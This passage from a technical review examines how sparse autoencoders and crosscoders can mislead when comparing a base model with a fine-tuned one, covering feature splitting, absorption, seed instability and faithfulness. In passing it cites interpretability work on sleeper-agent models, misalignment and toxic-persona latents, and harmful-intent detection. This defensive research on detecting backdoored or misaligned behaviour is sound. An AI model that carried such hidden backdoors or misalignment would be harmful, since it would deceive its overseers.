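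Their own organisms scored at least 98.9% without any added chat data. These models had learned biases in answering medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Adding chat data only made their written reasoning less like the original model's, for example by introducing bullet points.

The training data for these organisms included similar cases without the relevant patient characteristic, where the original answer was right. A constant offset could not produce the right answer in both kinds of case. This may be one reason for the high scores, although the training also used far fewer examples and only short answers. Near misses like these, such as the harmless requests that Xue and colleagues made from harmful ones, would be useful in any organism meant to test whether a tool can recognise a learned concept.

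## Feature splitting, absorption and the choice of dictionary

The number of new latents a comparison finds depends partly on the dictionary size, which the researcher chooses in advance. If one size gives three new latents for medical advice and another gives none, the count can't be a direct measure of what fine-tuning added. Treating it as one assumes that each latent matches one thing in the model, but several lines of research suggest that many don't.

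### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on their one-layer model. The dictionary with 512 latents had one that fired on base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. They called this replacement of one broad latent with several narrower ones in a larger dictionary feature splitting.

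The narrower latents can reflect real distinctions in the model. Of the three for base64, one fired mostly on letters, another on digits, and the third on base64 that encodes ordinary text. Similarly, a small dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical writing, which made words like "denominator" more likely. A larger one had a latent for "the" in writing about machine learning, which favoured "dataset" and "classifier". Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features" and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set. However, latents sometimes merged as well as split from one dictionary size to the next, so they don't form a simple tree.

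Splitting can make an old representation look new. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on the base model and another on the tuned model. The base model's SAE has a latent for medical text with decoder vector $m$, of length 1. The tuned model's SAE has a narrower latent for questions about doses, with decoder vector $m+1.5c$, where $c$ also has length 1 and is at right angles to $m$. The cosine between the two latents is

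$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+1.5^2}}\approx0.55$$

Researchers commonly require at least 0.7 for a match, so the dose latent would count as new. But the base model may have both directions, and its SAE may never have separated doses from other medical text. This is especially likely if the researcher trained only the second SAE on the fine-tuning data, because training on more medical text favors finer medical latents.

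A crosscoder reduces this problem because both models share one dictionary and their common features split together. However, decoupling can still assign some of the fragments to only one model.

### Feature absorption

With absorption, the broad latent remains but stops firing in some of the cases it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using the task of naming a word's first letter, which always has a clear right answer. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations of Gemma 2 2B and looked for latents that matched the probes.

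In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with S. It did not fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. Latent 1085, which responds to forms of "short", fired instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but the latent fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually does, so it added about the same amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Ablating latent 1085 affected the model's answer far more than ablating any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. The model had represented the first letter, but the SAE had put that information in the latent for "short".

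The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ the direction specific to "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" is $s+w$. One latent along $s$ and another along $w$ can reconstruct it with an L1 penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent along $(s+w)/\sqrt2$ reconstructs it equally well by firing at $\sqrt2$, provided the "starts with S" latent doesn't also fire. This reduces the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$. TopK also favours this solution because it uses one latent instead of two.

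The saving depends on one feature always accompanying the other. Chanin and colleagues showed this with four artificial features, one present in 25% of the examples and the other three in 5% each. When the features were independent, a four-latent SAE recovered them all. When one of the rarer features appeared only alongside the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on those examples. That latent's decoder vector still pointed in exactly the right direction, so comparing decoder vectors would not have revealed the problem.

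They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was worse in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general latent doesn't fire at all and one other latent clearly takes its place.

Absorption can make a concept learned in fine-tuning look like a surface cue, or the reverse. For example, if a tuned model represents harm but its dictionary has a separate latent for requests for poison, the harm latent may not fire on those requests. The harm latent would then fail a paraphrase test like that of Ma and colleagues.

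Absorption can also hide a new concept altogether. Suppose both models have a direction $w$ for requests for poison, and fine-tuning adds a harm direction $h$ that is always active on them. Ideally, a crosscoder would use a shared latent for $w$ and a tuned-only latent for $h$. Absorption instead produces a poison latent with decoder vector $w$ for the base model and $w+h$ for the tuned model. This latent has a relative norm of $1.41/2.41\approx0.59$ and a cosine of 0.71 between its two decoder vectors, so it looks like an old feature that has rotated slightly. If the dictionary has a separate latent for every common kind of harmful request, it may have no tuned-only harm latent.

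### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective to prevent this. They order the latents and require the first few thousand to rebuild the activation without help from the rest, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. With group sizes $m_1<m_2<\dots<m_n$, the main part of the loss is

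$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\lVert x-b_{\text{dec}}-\sum_{j\le m_i}z_j\,d_j\Big\rVert_2^2$$

In a small language model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". An SAE with 1,000 latents also had one for "Lily", and the general latent no longer fired on that name. A Matryoshka SAE prevents this. Its smallest group of latents has no room for a "Lily" latent but must still reconstruct the activation for "Lily", so the general latent has to keep firing on the name.

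The Matryoshka SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B had five groups of 2,048 to 65,536 latents. With an average of 40 active latents, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per first letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. However, it explained 70% of the variance rather than 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

The nested groups would help when comparing two models, because a broad latent and its narrower versions would appear in the same dictionary. But nesting probably protects rare concepts least, because their latents are likely to enter only with the last group, where no smaller group forces them to keep firing. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that nested training doesn't guarantee that the same latents recur across training runs or sparsity levels.

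### Latents made of other latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ask whether any dictionary size gives the right units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

SAE stitching tests completeness by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the smaller SAE's reconstruction improves, the added latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and it is called a novel latent. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already covered that information, which is now counted twice. Such a latent is called a reconstruction latent, and it can replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

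Testing every combination would take too long, so latents in the larger SAE were sorted by their highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller one. The cut-off was 0.7 for GPT-2 Small and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, so no single threshold suits every model. In GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE had no close counterpart in an SAE half that size, including one that fired on "make sure". The smaller SAE was missing information, so the absence of a latent from a dictionary is poor evidence that the model lacks the feature.

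Larger dictionaries aren't always better, because training for sparsity also encourages latents for combinations of concepts. Where a small SAE uses one latent for "blue" and another for "square", a larger one may have a single "blue square" latent. That latent would be new to the dictionary without being a new concept in the model.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder vectors of another SAE. It described 49,152 latents with 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents including ones for science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. A language model given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

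A researcher could check a tuned-only latent in the same way, by trying to build its decoder vector from a few of the base model's latents. A good fit would suggest that the latent combines features the base model already had. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so this kind of breakdown leaves much of a typical latent unexplained. The part of the Einstein latent that "science" and "Germany" don't explain may be specific to him, so a partial breakdown doesn't show that the model has no separate representation of him.

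### Different seeds, different latents

SAE training starts from random weights, so a different seed can produce a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same activations of Pythia 160M, in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the latents one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 latents each and different seeds shared 30% of their latents.

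If a researcher mistook these two Pythia SAEs for SAEs of a base model and a tuned model, they would find about 19,000 latents without a match, even though both SAEs were trained on the same model. Anyone who matches separately trained SAEs therefore needs a baseline that compares two SAEs trained on the base model with different seeds. Even latents that are easy to describe can depend on the seed. One that appeared with only one of two seeds fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its firing well.

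Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs. In model diffing, BatchTopK, a close relative of TopK, avoids the false exclusivity of the L1 penalty but may make the list of latents depend more on the seed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at which latents fail to recur. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent of one SAE had a counterpart in the others. The average was about 75%, which is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures but comes from a different model and a smaller dictionary. Most latents recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

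The unstable latents were mostly detectors for surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. Removing unstable latents did little damage to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for how rarely they fire. A tuned-only latent that appears under only one seed is therefore more likely to detect a surface cue.

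Rejecting every such latent would be too strict, because a concept taught by narrow fine-tuning may be rare in the text used to train the dictionary, and rarer latents were less stable. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents together covered much the same region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions differed. Two dictionaries can describe the same plane with different pairs of directions. Comparing the regions that groups of latents span would avoid treating differences in individual directions as a difference between the models.

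### Concepts on curves and surfaces

A model may represent some concepts along curves or curved surfaces, called feature manifolds, rather than as single directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed only in a day, a temperature, an age or a colour, and found that the activations lay along such manifolds. The days of the week, for example, formed a loop. Moving an activation gradually from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses this structure.

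Two coordinates are enough to describe a loop in a plane. Latents can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least three latents to reconstruct every point on the loop. It can also use dozens, each firing on a short stretch, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. They found that real SAEs mix the two approaches, with many overlapping latents and none that represents the whole concept. Different tilings can work equally well, which may partly explain why the latents an SAE learns depend on the random seed. Steering with one of these latents can push the activation off the loop, so a weak steering effect doesn't show that the model doesn't use the concept.

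Tiling could also use up a dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among features. If feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and gets $n_i$ latents, the total loss is

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i),\qquad p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)},\qquad L_i(n_i)=n_i^{-\beta}$$

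A feature with a single direction needs only one latent, so a larger dictionary can use its extra latents to find rarer features. If a feature lies along a curve, each extra latent spent on it reduces the loss a little more. When that benefit declines slowly enough ($\beta<\alpha$), adding a latent to a common curve can reduce the loss more than giving a rare feature its first latent. The number of features found then grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, ten times as many latents find about 5.4 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a curve, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

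Real SAEs may not behave this badly. When Michaud and colleagues let the artificial data vary in distance from the origin as well as in position along the curve, extra latents soon stopped helping. They don't know which geometry is more realistic.

Curves can cause both false positives and misses when two SAEs are compared. If a base model's SAE divides the severity of symptoms into four ranges and a fine-tuned model's SAE divides it into ten, several of the ten will look new even if the curve has not changed. A rare concept that fine-tuning did add may also get no latent. Bhalla and colleagues suggest looking for groups of latents that tend to fire together or exclude one another, and treating each group as a single unit.

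### One comparison at two sizes

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on medical advice, and a researcher trains two crosscoders on the base and tuned models. The one with 16,384 latents has a shared latent for medical text and no tuned-only latent for medical advice. The one with 65,536 latents has three tuned-only latents, for doses, symptoms and when to see a doctor. The smaller crosscoder may have had too few latents to capture a new feature, or the larger one may have split a feature that the base model already had.

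Stitching can help decide. The researcher either adds the dose latent from the larger crosscoder to the smaller one or replaces the smaller one's shared medical latent with it, then measures the squared error for the tuned model on questions about doses. Let $m$ be the direction for medical text, which both models have, and let $n$ be a possible extra direction in the tuned model, where $m$ and $n$ have length 1 and are at right angles.

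| What the dose latent represents | Its decoder vector | Error before | After adding | After swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something the smaller crosscoder missed | $n$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A fragment of the old medical latent | $m$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A blend of both | $m+n$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last two cases, the larger crosscoder must also have base-only latents that rebuild $m$ for the base model, so looking for those is a quick first check.

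Finding $n$ shows that the smaller crosscoder missed something in the tuned model, but the base model may have it too. To find out, the researcher needs to measure how strongly $n$ is present in the base model's activations on the same questions. Latent Scaling can measure this, although it still misses rotated directions. For a blend, the researcher should subtract $m$ first. Otherwise the ratio would be 0.5 even if $n$ were entirely new, because half of the blend is old.

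The researcher should then repeat this for the other two latents and compare what remains. If all three leave the same $n$, fine-tuning added one direction, and the larger dictionary split it into three latents. Training again with other seeds would show whether the result depends on the seed.

### The case for stable units

The most optimistic reply to these problems comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds each representation from a few items on a fixed list of features, which they call atoms. They prove that larger dictionaries should then recover more and more of the list, starting with the most common atoms. If atom $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of the inputs, a well-trained dictionary with $m$ latents and the right sparsity recovers it whenever

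$$p_i\ \ge\ C\,T(m)$$

where $T(m)$ is the combined frequency of all atoms rarer than the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall with the square of an atom's rank, the guaranteed number of atoms grows only with the square root of $m$. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more.

They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. In the dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 73% of the latents for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger dictionary, where a match meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Matching latents by when they fire gave 60% and 66%. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents.

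The theory also predicts that a general latent lost to splitting will return in a large enough dictionary. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent fired on at least 88% of the words beginning with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the most general one still fired on all the "ah" words but on only 24% to 39% of the words in each other group. With 131,072, a general latent again fired on at least 93% of each group, alongside separate latents for each pair of letters. Peng and colleagues explain the result at 2,048 as blends of a general atom with a specific one.

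However, they had also raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. When they gave the smaller dictionaries 128 as well, the general latent no longer disappeared. Excessive sparsity may therefore cause more of the splitting than dictionary size does. That could partly explain why Chanin and colleagues saw more absorption in larger dictionaries, since they did not raise the number of active latents in proportion to dictionary size.

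The persistence figures also don't rule out absorption. A latent that keeps its direction but stops firing in some of the cases it should cover, as in Chanin and colleagues' artificial example, would still count as persistent. The lower figures for firing patterns are more relevant, though a correlation of 0.7 is also compatible with some missed cases.

The larger uncertainty is whether the results apply to chat models. An embedding summarises a finished text, while a chat model's activations must also help predict the next token. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural next test. If the theory held there, researchers could train dictionaries of several sizes with suitable sparsity and keep only the tuned-only latents that persist in every larger dictionary. A medical latent that first appears at size 65,536 and persists at 131,072 and 262,144 would be a much better candidate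 for something real than one that splits again. The size at which it first appears would matter less, because rarer atoms should first appear in larger dictionaries.

However, researchers would need to include enough harmful requests in the dictionary's training text to make a harm feature common, because a feature that is active on one token in a million could fall below the threshold in any dictionary of practical size. Persistence across dictionary sizes also would not show that a latent follows a meaning, since the general latent that returned at 131,072 detects words that begin with "a".

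## Faithfulness: whether the dictionary describes the model

A latent that turns up at every dictionary size and with every seed may still be a product of how SAEs work, and match nothing in the model. Researchers who call a dictionary faithful can mean any of three things:

- Reconstruction: the dictionary rebuilds the activations accurately.
- Recovery: the latents match the features that the model represents.
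- Causal accuracy: changing a latent changes the model's output as the latent's description predicts.

SAE training optimises only reconstruction, but the claim that fine-tuning installed a concept depends on recovery and causal accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues give an extreme example of why good reconstruction doesn't guarantee either. An infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly with one active latent per token, by having a separate latent for each activation. Such a dictionary would be a lookup table and would teach us nothing about the model.

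### Accurate reconstruction with the wrong features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them, at varying strengths, for each example. Then they trained four kinds of SAE with matching settings, 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, though nobody knows the right settings in advance for a real model. For each true direction, they looked for a decoder vector close to it.

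In one version, every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200 features, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, although all three explained about two thirds of the variance. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one example in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

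A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, all unrelated to the features, the closest to any given activation will typically have a cosine of about 0.35 with it, and so account for $0.35^2$, or 12%, of its squared length. If each further direction removes 12% of what is left, 20 directions leave $0.88^{20}$, or about 8%. An SAE's encoder will do worse because it has to pick all 20 in one step, but a dictionary can still reach 71% with mostly wrong directions.

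The test may be harder than real conditions in one respect, because its features interfere with each other more. With 20 random directions of strength 1 present at once in 100 dimensions, the typical interference when reading one feature is about $\sqrt{20/100}\approx0.45$, almost half the feature's own strength. With 160 present in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, it would be about 0.26. Korznikov and colleagues expect real activations to be harder than the test because real features are correlated, but the lower interference would tend to make them easier.

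Even so, the result raises two concerns for model diffing. BatchTopK, which avoids most of the false exclusivity that the L1 penalty causes, was among the designs that recovered least. A concept taught by narrow fine-tuning is also likely to be rare in the dictionary's training text, and all four designs failed on rare concepts.

### Scores that a partly random dictionary can reach

On real activations, researchers have to rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested how high a dictionary can score when one part of it stays at or near its random starting values. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, they trained three restricted versions of each SAE. The first had its decoder vectors frozen at random values. The second had a frozen encoder, so random directions determined what each latent responded to. The third could adjust its decoder vectors, but each had to keep a cosine similarity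 of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

In the main comparison, the best handicapped version scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Their respective scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing. Probing means predicting a concept, such as the topic of a news story, from a single latent. The editing test copies the values of some latents from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Its score is the average of how often the model then places Paris in Japan and how often it still gives French as the language spoken in Paris.

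The versions look less alike when we compare each one with the trained SAE separately. These are the results for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

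The last two scales effectively start at 0.5. Guessing gets 0.5 on probing, and an edit that changes nothing would get about 0.5 on editing, because it never moves Paris to Japan but always leaves the language alone. On editing, the trained SAE scores 0.22 above 0.5, about four times the 0.05 margin of the version with a frozen decoder. Across all the models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three training runs per version. Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their baselines "match" trained SAEs is therefore too strong.

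The version that comes closest is also the least random, because a decoder vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point still has a component of length 0.6 that training can point anywhere, including along a real feature. Its encoder is also free to learn when each latent fires, and the interpretability and probing scores depend only on that.

The interpretability scores are still a problem for anyone who uses a new latent's description as evidence that it matches a feature. Even with a frozen encoder, where each latent responds to a randomly chosen direction, about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. If trained latents and partly random ones get similar scores, a high score is very weak evidence of a match.

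### Interpretable latents in models that have learned nothing

Another control trains the SAE normally, but on a language model whose weights have been replaced with random numbers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies of those models. They then computed automated interpretability scores for 100 latents from each SAE.

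The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained version did better in smaller models. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers fed in a new random vector each time a token appeared.

A random model has learned nothing, but the text that goes into it is already structured. Suppose each input is a sparse sum $x=Dz$, where $z$ records which of many properties are present and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

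$$Wx=(WD)\,z$$

This has the same sparse code $z$ but different directions, so an SAE may still recover $z$. In small simulations, random networks seemed to make such inputs even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in full-size models.

They did find a measure that separates the trained and random models. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy

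$$H=-\sum_t p_t\ln p_t$$

measures how widely the activation is spread. A latent that fires only on "bomb" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different words has an entropy of $\ln 8\approx2.1$. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the random models it tended to be lower, and the latents did not become more complex with depth.

The random models' latents were therefore largely detectors for one or a few words. They still got good interpretability scores because a description like "the word bomb" is accurate for such a latent. Entropy would be a quick first check on a latent that seems new after fine-tuning, but a latent that responds to a list of eight harm words would pass as easily as one that responds to the concept of harm.

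Karvonen and colleagues got more favourable results when they compared SAEs on Pythia-1B before and after its original training. The trained model's SAEs scored only slightly higher on interpretability, in line with the other study. But they did much better on probing and on removing an unwanted cue from a classifier, such as gender from one meant to recognise professions. The untrained model's SAEs did about as badly as reading single entries of the activation, or worse.

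The random model scored better on one measure, which tests whether ablating the latents for one concept damages the classifier for that concept without damaging the others. Karvonen and colleagues caution that this comparison may mislead because the random model's classifiers were much less accurate to begin with. The same caution applies to the results in favour of the trained model, because its activations contained more usable information. A probe on the full activation was right 94% of the time in the trained model and 84% in the random one. Probing scores therefore depend on what the model has learned, but that doesn't show that the SAE has divided that knowledge into the right units.

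### What the dictionary leaves out

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that the reconstruction error is partly predictable from the original activation, so researchers can't ignore it as random noise. For SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, a linear map from the activation explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A similar prediction of the error's squared length explained 70% to 95% of the variance in that length.

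Missing features would make the size of the SAE's error linearly predictable from the activation. Suppose all the model's features have directions at right angles, and each is either absent or present at strength 1. If the SAE misses some of them and reconstructs the rest exactly, the error's squared length equals the number of missed features that are present. The dot product of the activation with the sum of the missed directions gives the same number, so a linear function of the activation would predict the squared length perfectly.

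Some of the error can't be predicted linearly. As dictionaries grew with the number of active latents held fixed, this part of the error stayed about the same size in the middle layers. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the linearly predictable and unpredictable parts separately, the SAE trained on the unpredictable part had less accurate reconstructions and less interpretable latents. They suspect that this part contains few features that a larger dictionary could still learn. Larger SAEs also mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

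Adding either part of the SAE's error back restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the model does use what the SAE misses. If a researcher finds no new latent after fine-tuning, training a bigger SAE therefore can't settle whether the model learned something new, because the new information may be in a part of the activation that SAEs of every size reconstruct badly.

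To measure the total damage, researchers splice the SAE into the model, so that later layers receive the rebuilt activation. They then measure the loss, which is lower the better the model predicts the next token. The usual score is

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{H_0-H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_0-H}$$

where $H$ is the normal loss, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the SAE in place and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. Zeros ruin the model, which makes the score generous. If the three losses are 2.0, 2.2 and 12.0, the SAE recovers 98% of the loss. But loss falls slowly as developers spend more on training, so an increase of 0.2 can undo a large part of it.

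When Gao and colleagues spliced their SAE of 16 million latents into GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. Fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than the nine tenths lost, so something learned in fine-tuning could easily end up in the SAE's reconstruction error. This comparison is loose, because compute doesn't measure concepts. In Minder and colleagues' crosscoder, the error did contain much of the behavioural difference between the base and chat models.

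### Detecting concepts that researchers already have

If latents match a model's concepts, they should help detect those concepts, especially when labelled examples are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 data sets, mostly with Gemma 2 9B. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines and telling whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the latents that differed most between the two classes.

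They then tested whether SAE probes would help a researcher who already picks the best of five standard methods, such as logistic regression on the full activation, using validation data. Adding SAE probes to the choices brought no improvement on average, whether examples were plentiful, scarce or unevenly divided between the classes. For training data with wrong labels, or test texts unlike the training texts, they compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probes usually did worse. Overall, SAE probes beat the standard methods on only 2.2% of the data sets.

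Using latents from every token of a text, not just the last one, raised that share to 19.6%. But when the researchers also gave the standard methods a good way of combining tokens, the share dropped to 8.7%. An earlier report from Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAEs, and Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a weak baseline may explain that advantage.

A latent whose description names a concept may be detecting a surface pattern. One latent, automatically described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with a score of 0.99, where chance is 0.5. On French translations of those sentences it scored 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Another latent helped to separate human text from ChatGPT's because it fired on full stops, and ChatGPT's texts more often ended with one.

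A Google DeepMind test bears even more directly on whether a model has a harm latent. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also take much less compute. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. SAEs also did worse than even simple baselines at steering Gemma 2 models, as Wu, Arora and colleagues reported in *AxBench* (2025).

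In a discussion of the DeepMind results, Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that probing doesn't test whether an SAE has decomposed the activations well, because even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalise better. In his view, the experiments test a general claim about classifiers, that they generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

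A member of the DeepMind team replied that slightly worse results would have been acceptable, but that a clear gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concept, either because they were poor SAEs or because harmful intent is not one of the model's own concepts. Another commenter expanded on the second possibility, saying that the model might have a concept that matches the benchmark's definition of harmful intent in nearly every case. A latent that matched the model's concept exactly would then score lower than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels.

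This is a good defense of SAEs, because someone who asks what fine-tuning taught a model wants to know the model's version of the concept. But it would not apply to the "living room" latent unless the model has an English-only concept of living rooms.

### Finding concepts that nobody was looking for

The strongest defence of SAEs is that they should be used to discover unknown concepts rather than detect known ones. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) distinguishes probing and steering, where the researcher supplies the concept, from discovery, where the concept is the result. It argues that the negative findings concern probing and steering, while recent successes mostly involve discovery. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can't find a concept that nobody has thought to label.

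This fits the best SAE results on fine-tuning, since Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona latent without first collecting examples of such characters' speech. Some latents have also passed causal tests with proper controls. For example, Vetter and colleagues compared steering with misalignment-related latents to steering with random ones. These tests are good evidence about those particular latents, even if the rest of the dictionary is poor.

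The random baselines don't contradict this. They show that certain scores can't distinguish good latents from bad ones, not that all latents are bad. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find only what is in a random model.

Marks thinks SAEs are more valuable for separating a known concept from a known cue, when no available data separates them, than for discovery. Suppose every professor in a set of biographies is a man and every nurse is a woman. A classifier trained on them to predict profession will partly rely on gender. If the SAE has separate latents for gender, a person can identify them from their descriptions and remove them, without needing labelled examples of female professors or male nurses. Separating harm from harm words is a similar problem. However,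 Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, so the example is weaker evidence for SAEs than it first seemed.

Simpler methods may also suggest hypotheses as good as those from SAEs, though this remains an open question. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed the full stops by looking at latents, but they later found that logistic regression over ordinary text pointed to punctuation too. By then they knew what to look for, so the SAE still contributed something by revealing the pattern first.

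Sparse autoencoders can be defended as a tool for generating hypotheses, which can be useful even if it is often wrong, provided that someone tests each hypothesis by other means. But such a tool can't support a claim that fine-tuning added nothing, or a count of how many concepts it added.

### Which criticisms matter when comparing two models

A dictionary with the wrong directions can still show where two models differ. Suppose fine-tuning adds a direction $n$ that is present only on harmful requests, at strength 1, and the dictionary's closest latent has a cosine of 0.4 with $n$. The two models' activations then differ by 0.4 along the latent's direction on harmful requests and by nothing elsewhere. A researcher who reads the passages where they differ will find the harmful requests, even though the latent matches no feature of either model.

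The same researcher could misdescribe the latent by reading the passages on which it fires most. If the latent's direction also overlaps with old features for chemistry and cooking, the description may be about those topics. Poor recovery is therefore a bigger problem for naming what fine-tuning changed than for locating it.

The poor results on probing matter less when comparing two models than when studying one, because researchers don't compare models to get a better classifier for a concept they can already label. But a tuned-only latent could have as convincing a description as the "living room" latent and be just as narrow. The weakness of interpretability scores matters as much as it does for a single model, since a researcher with a list of exclusive latents usually reads their descriptions first. Missing rare features matters more, since fine-tuning may have added one.

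### Comparisons with nothing to find

In model diffing, a researcher can create a counterpart to a random baseline by running the whole procedure on two models that do not differ in the concept of interest and counting the latents that still look new.

The simplest version compares a model with an identical copy, as Kassem and colleagues did for Delta-Crosscoder. This check is easy to pass because both copies produce the same activations, so no feature can have rotated or become stronger, and complete shrinkage can't affect one copy more than the other. It would still catch some cases of decoupling, because an L1 crosscoder could split a shared feature into two exclusive latents.

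Other studies have included stricter controls. Bricken and colleagues repeated their sleeper-agent analysis on a model without the sleeper-agent training, and Vetter and colleagues subtracted the activations of a model trained on good advice.

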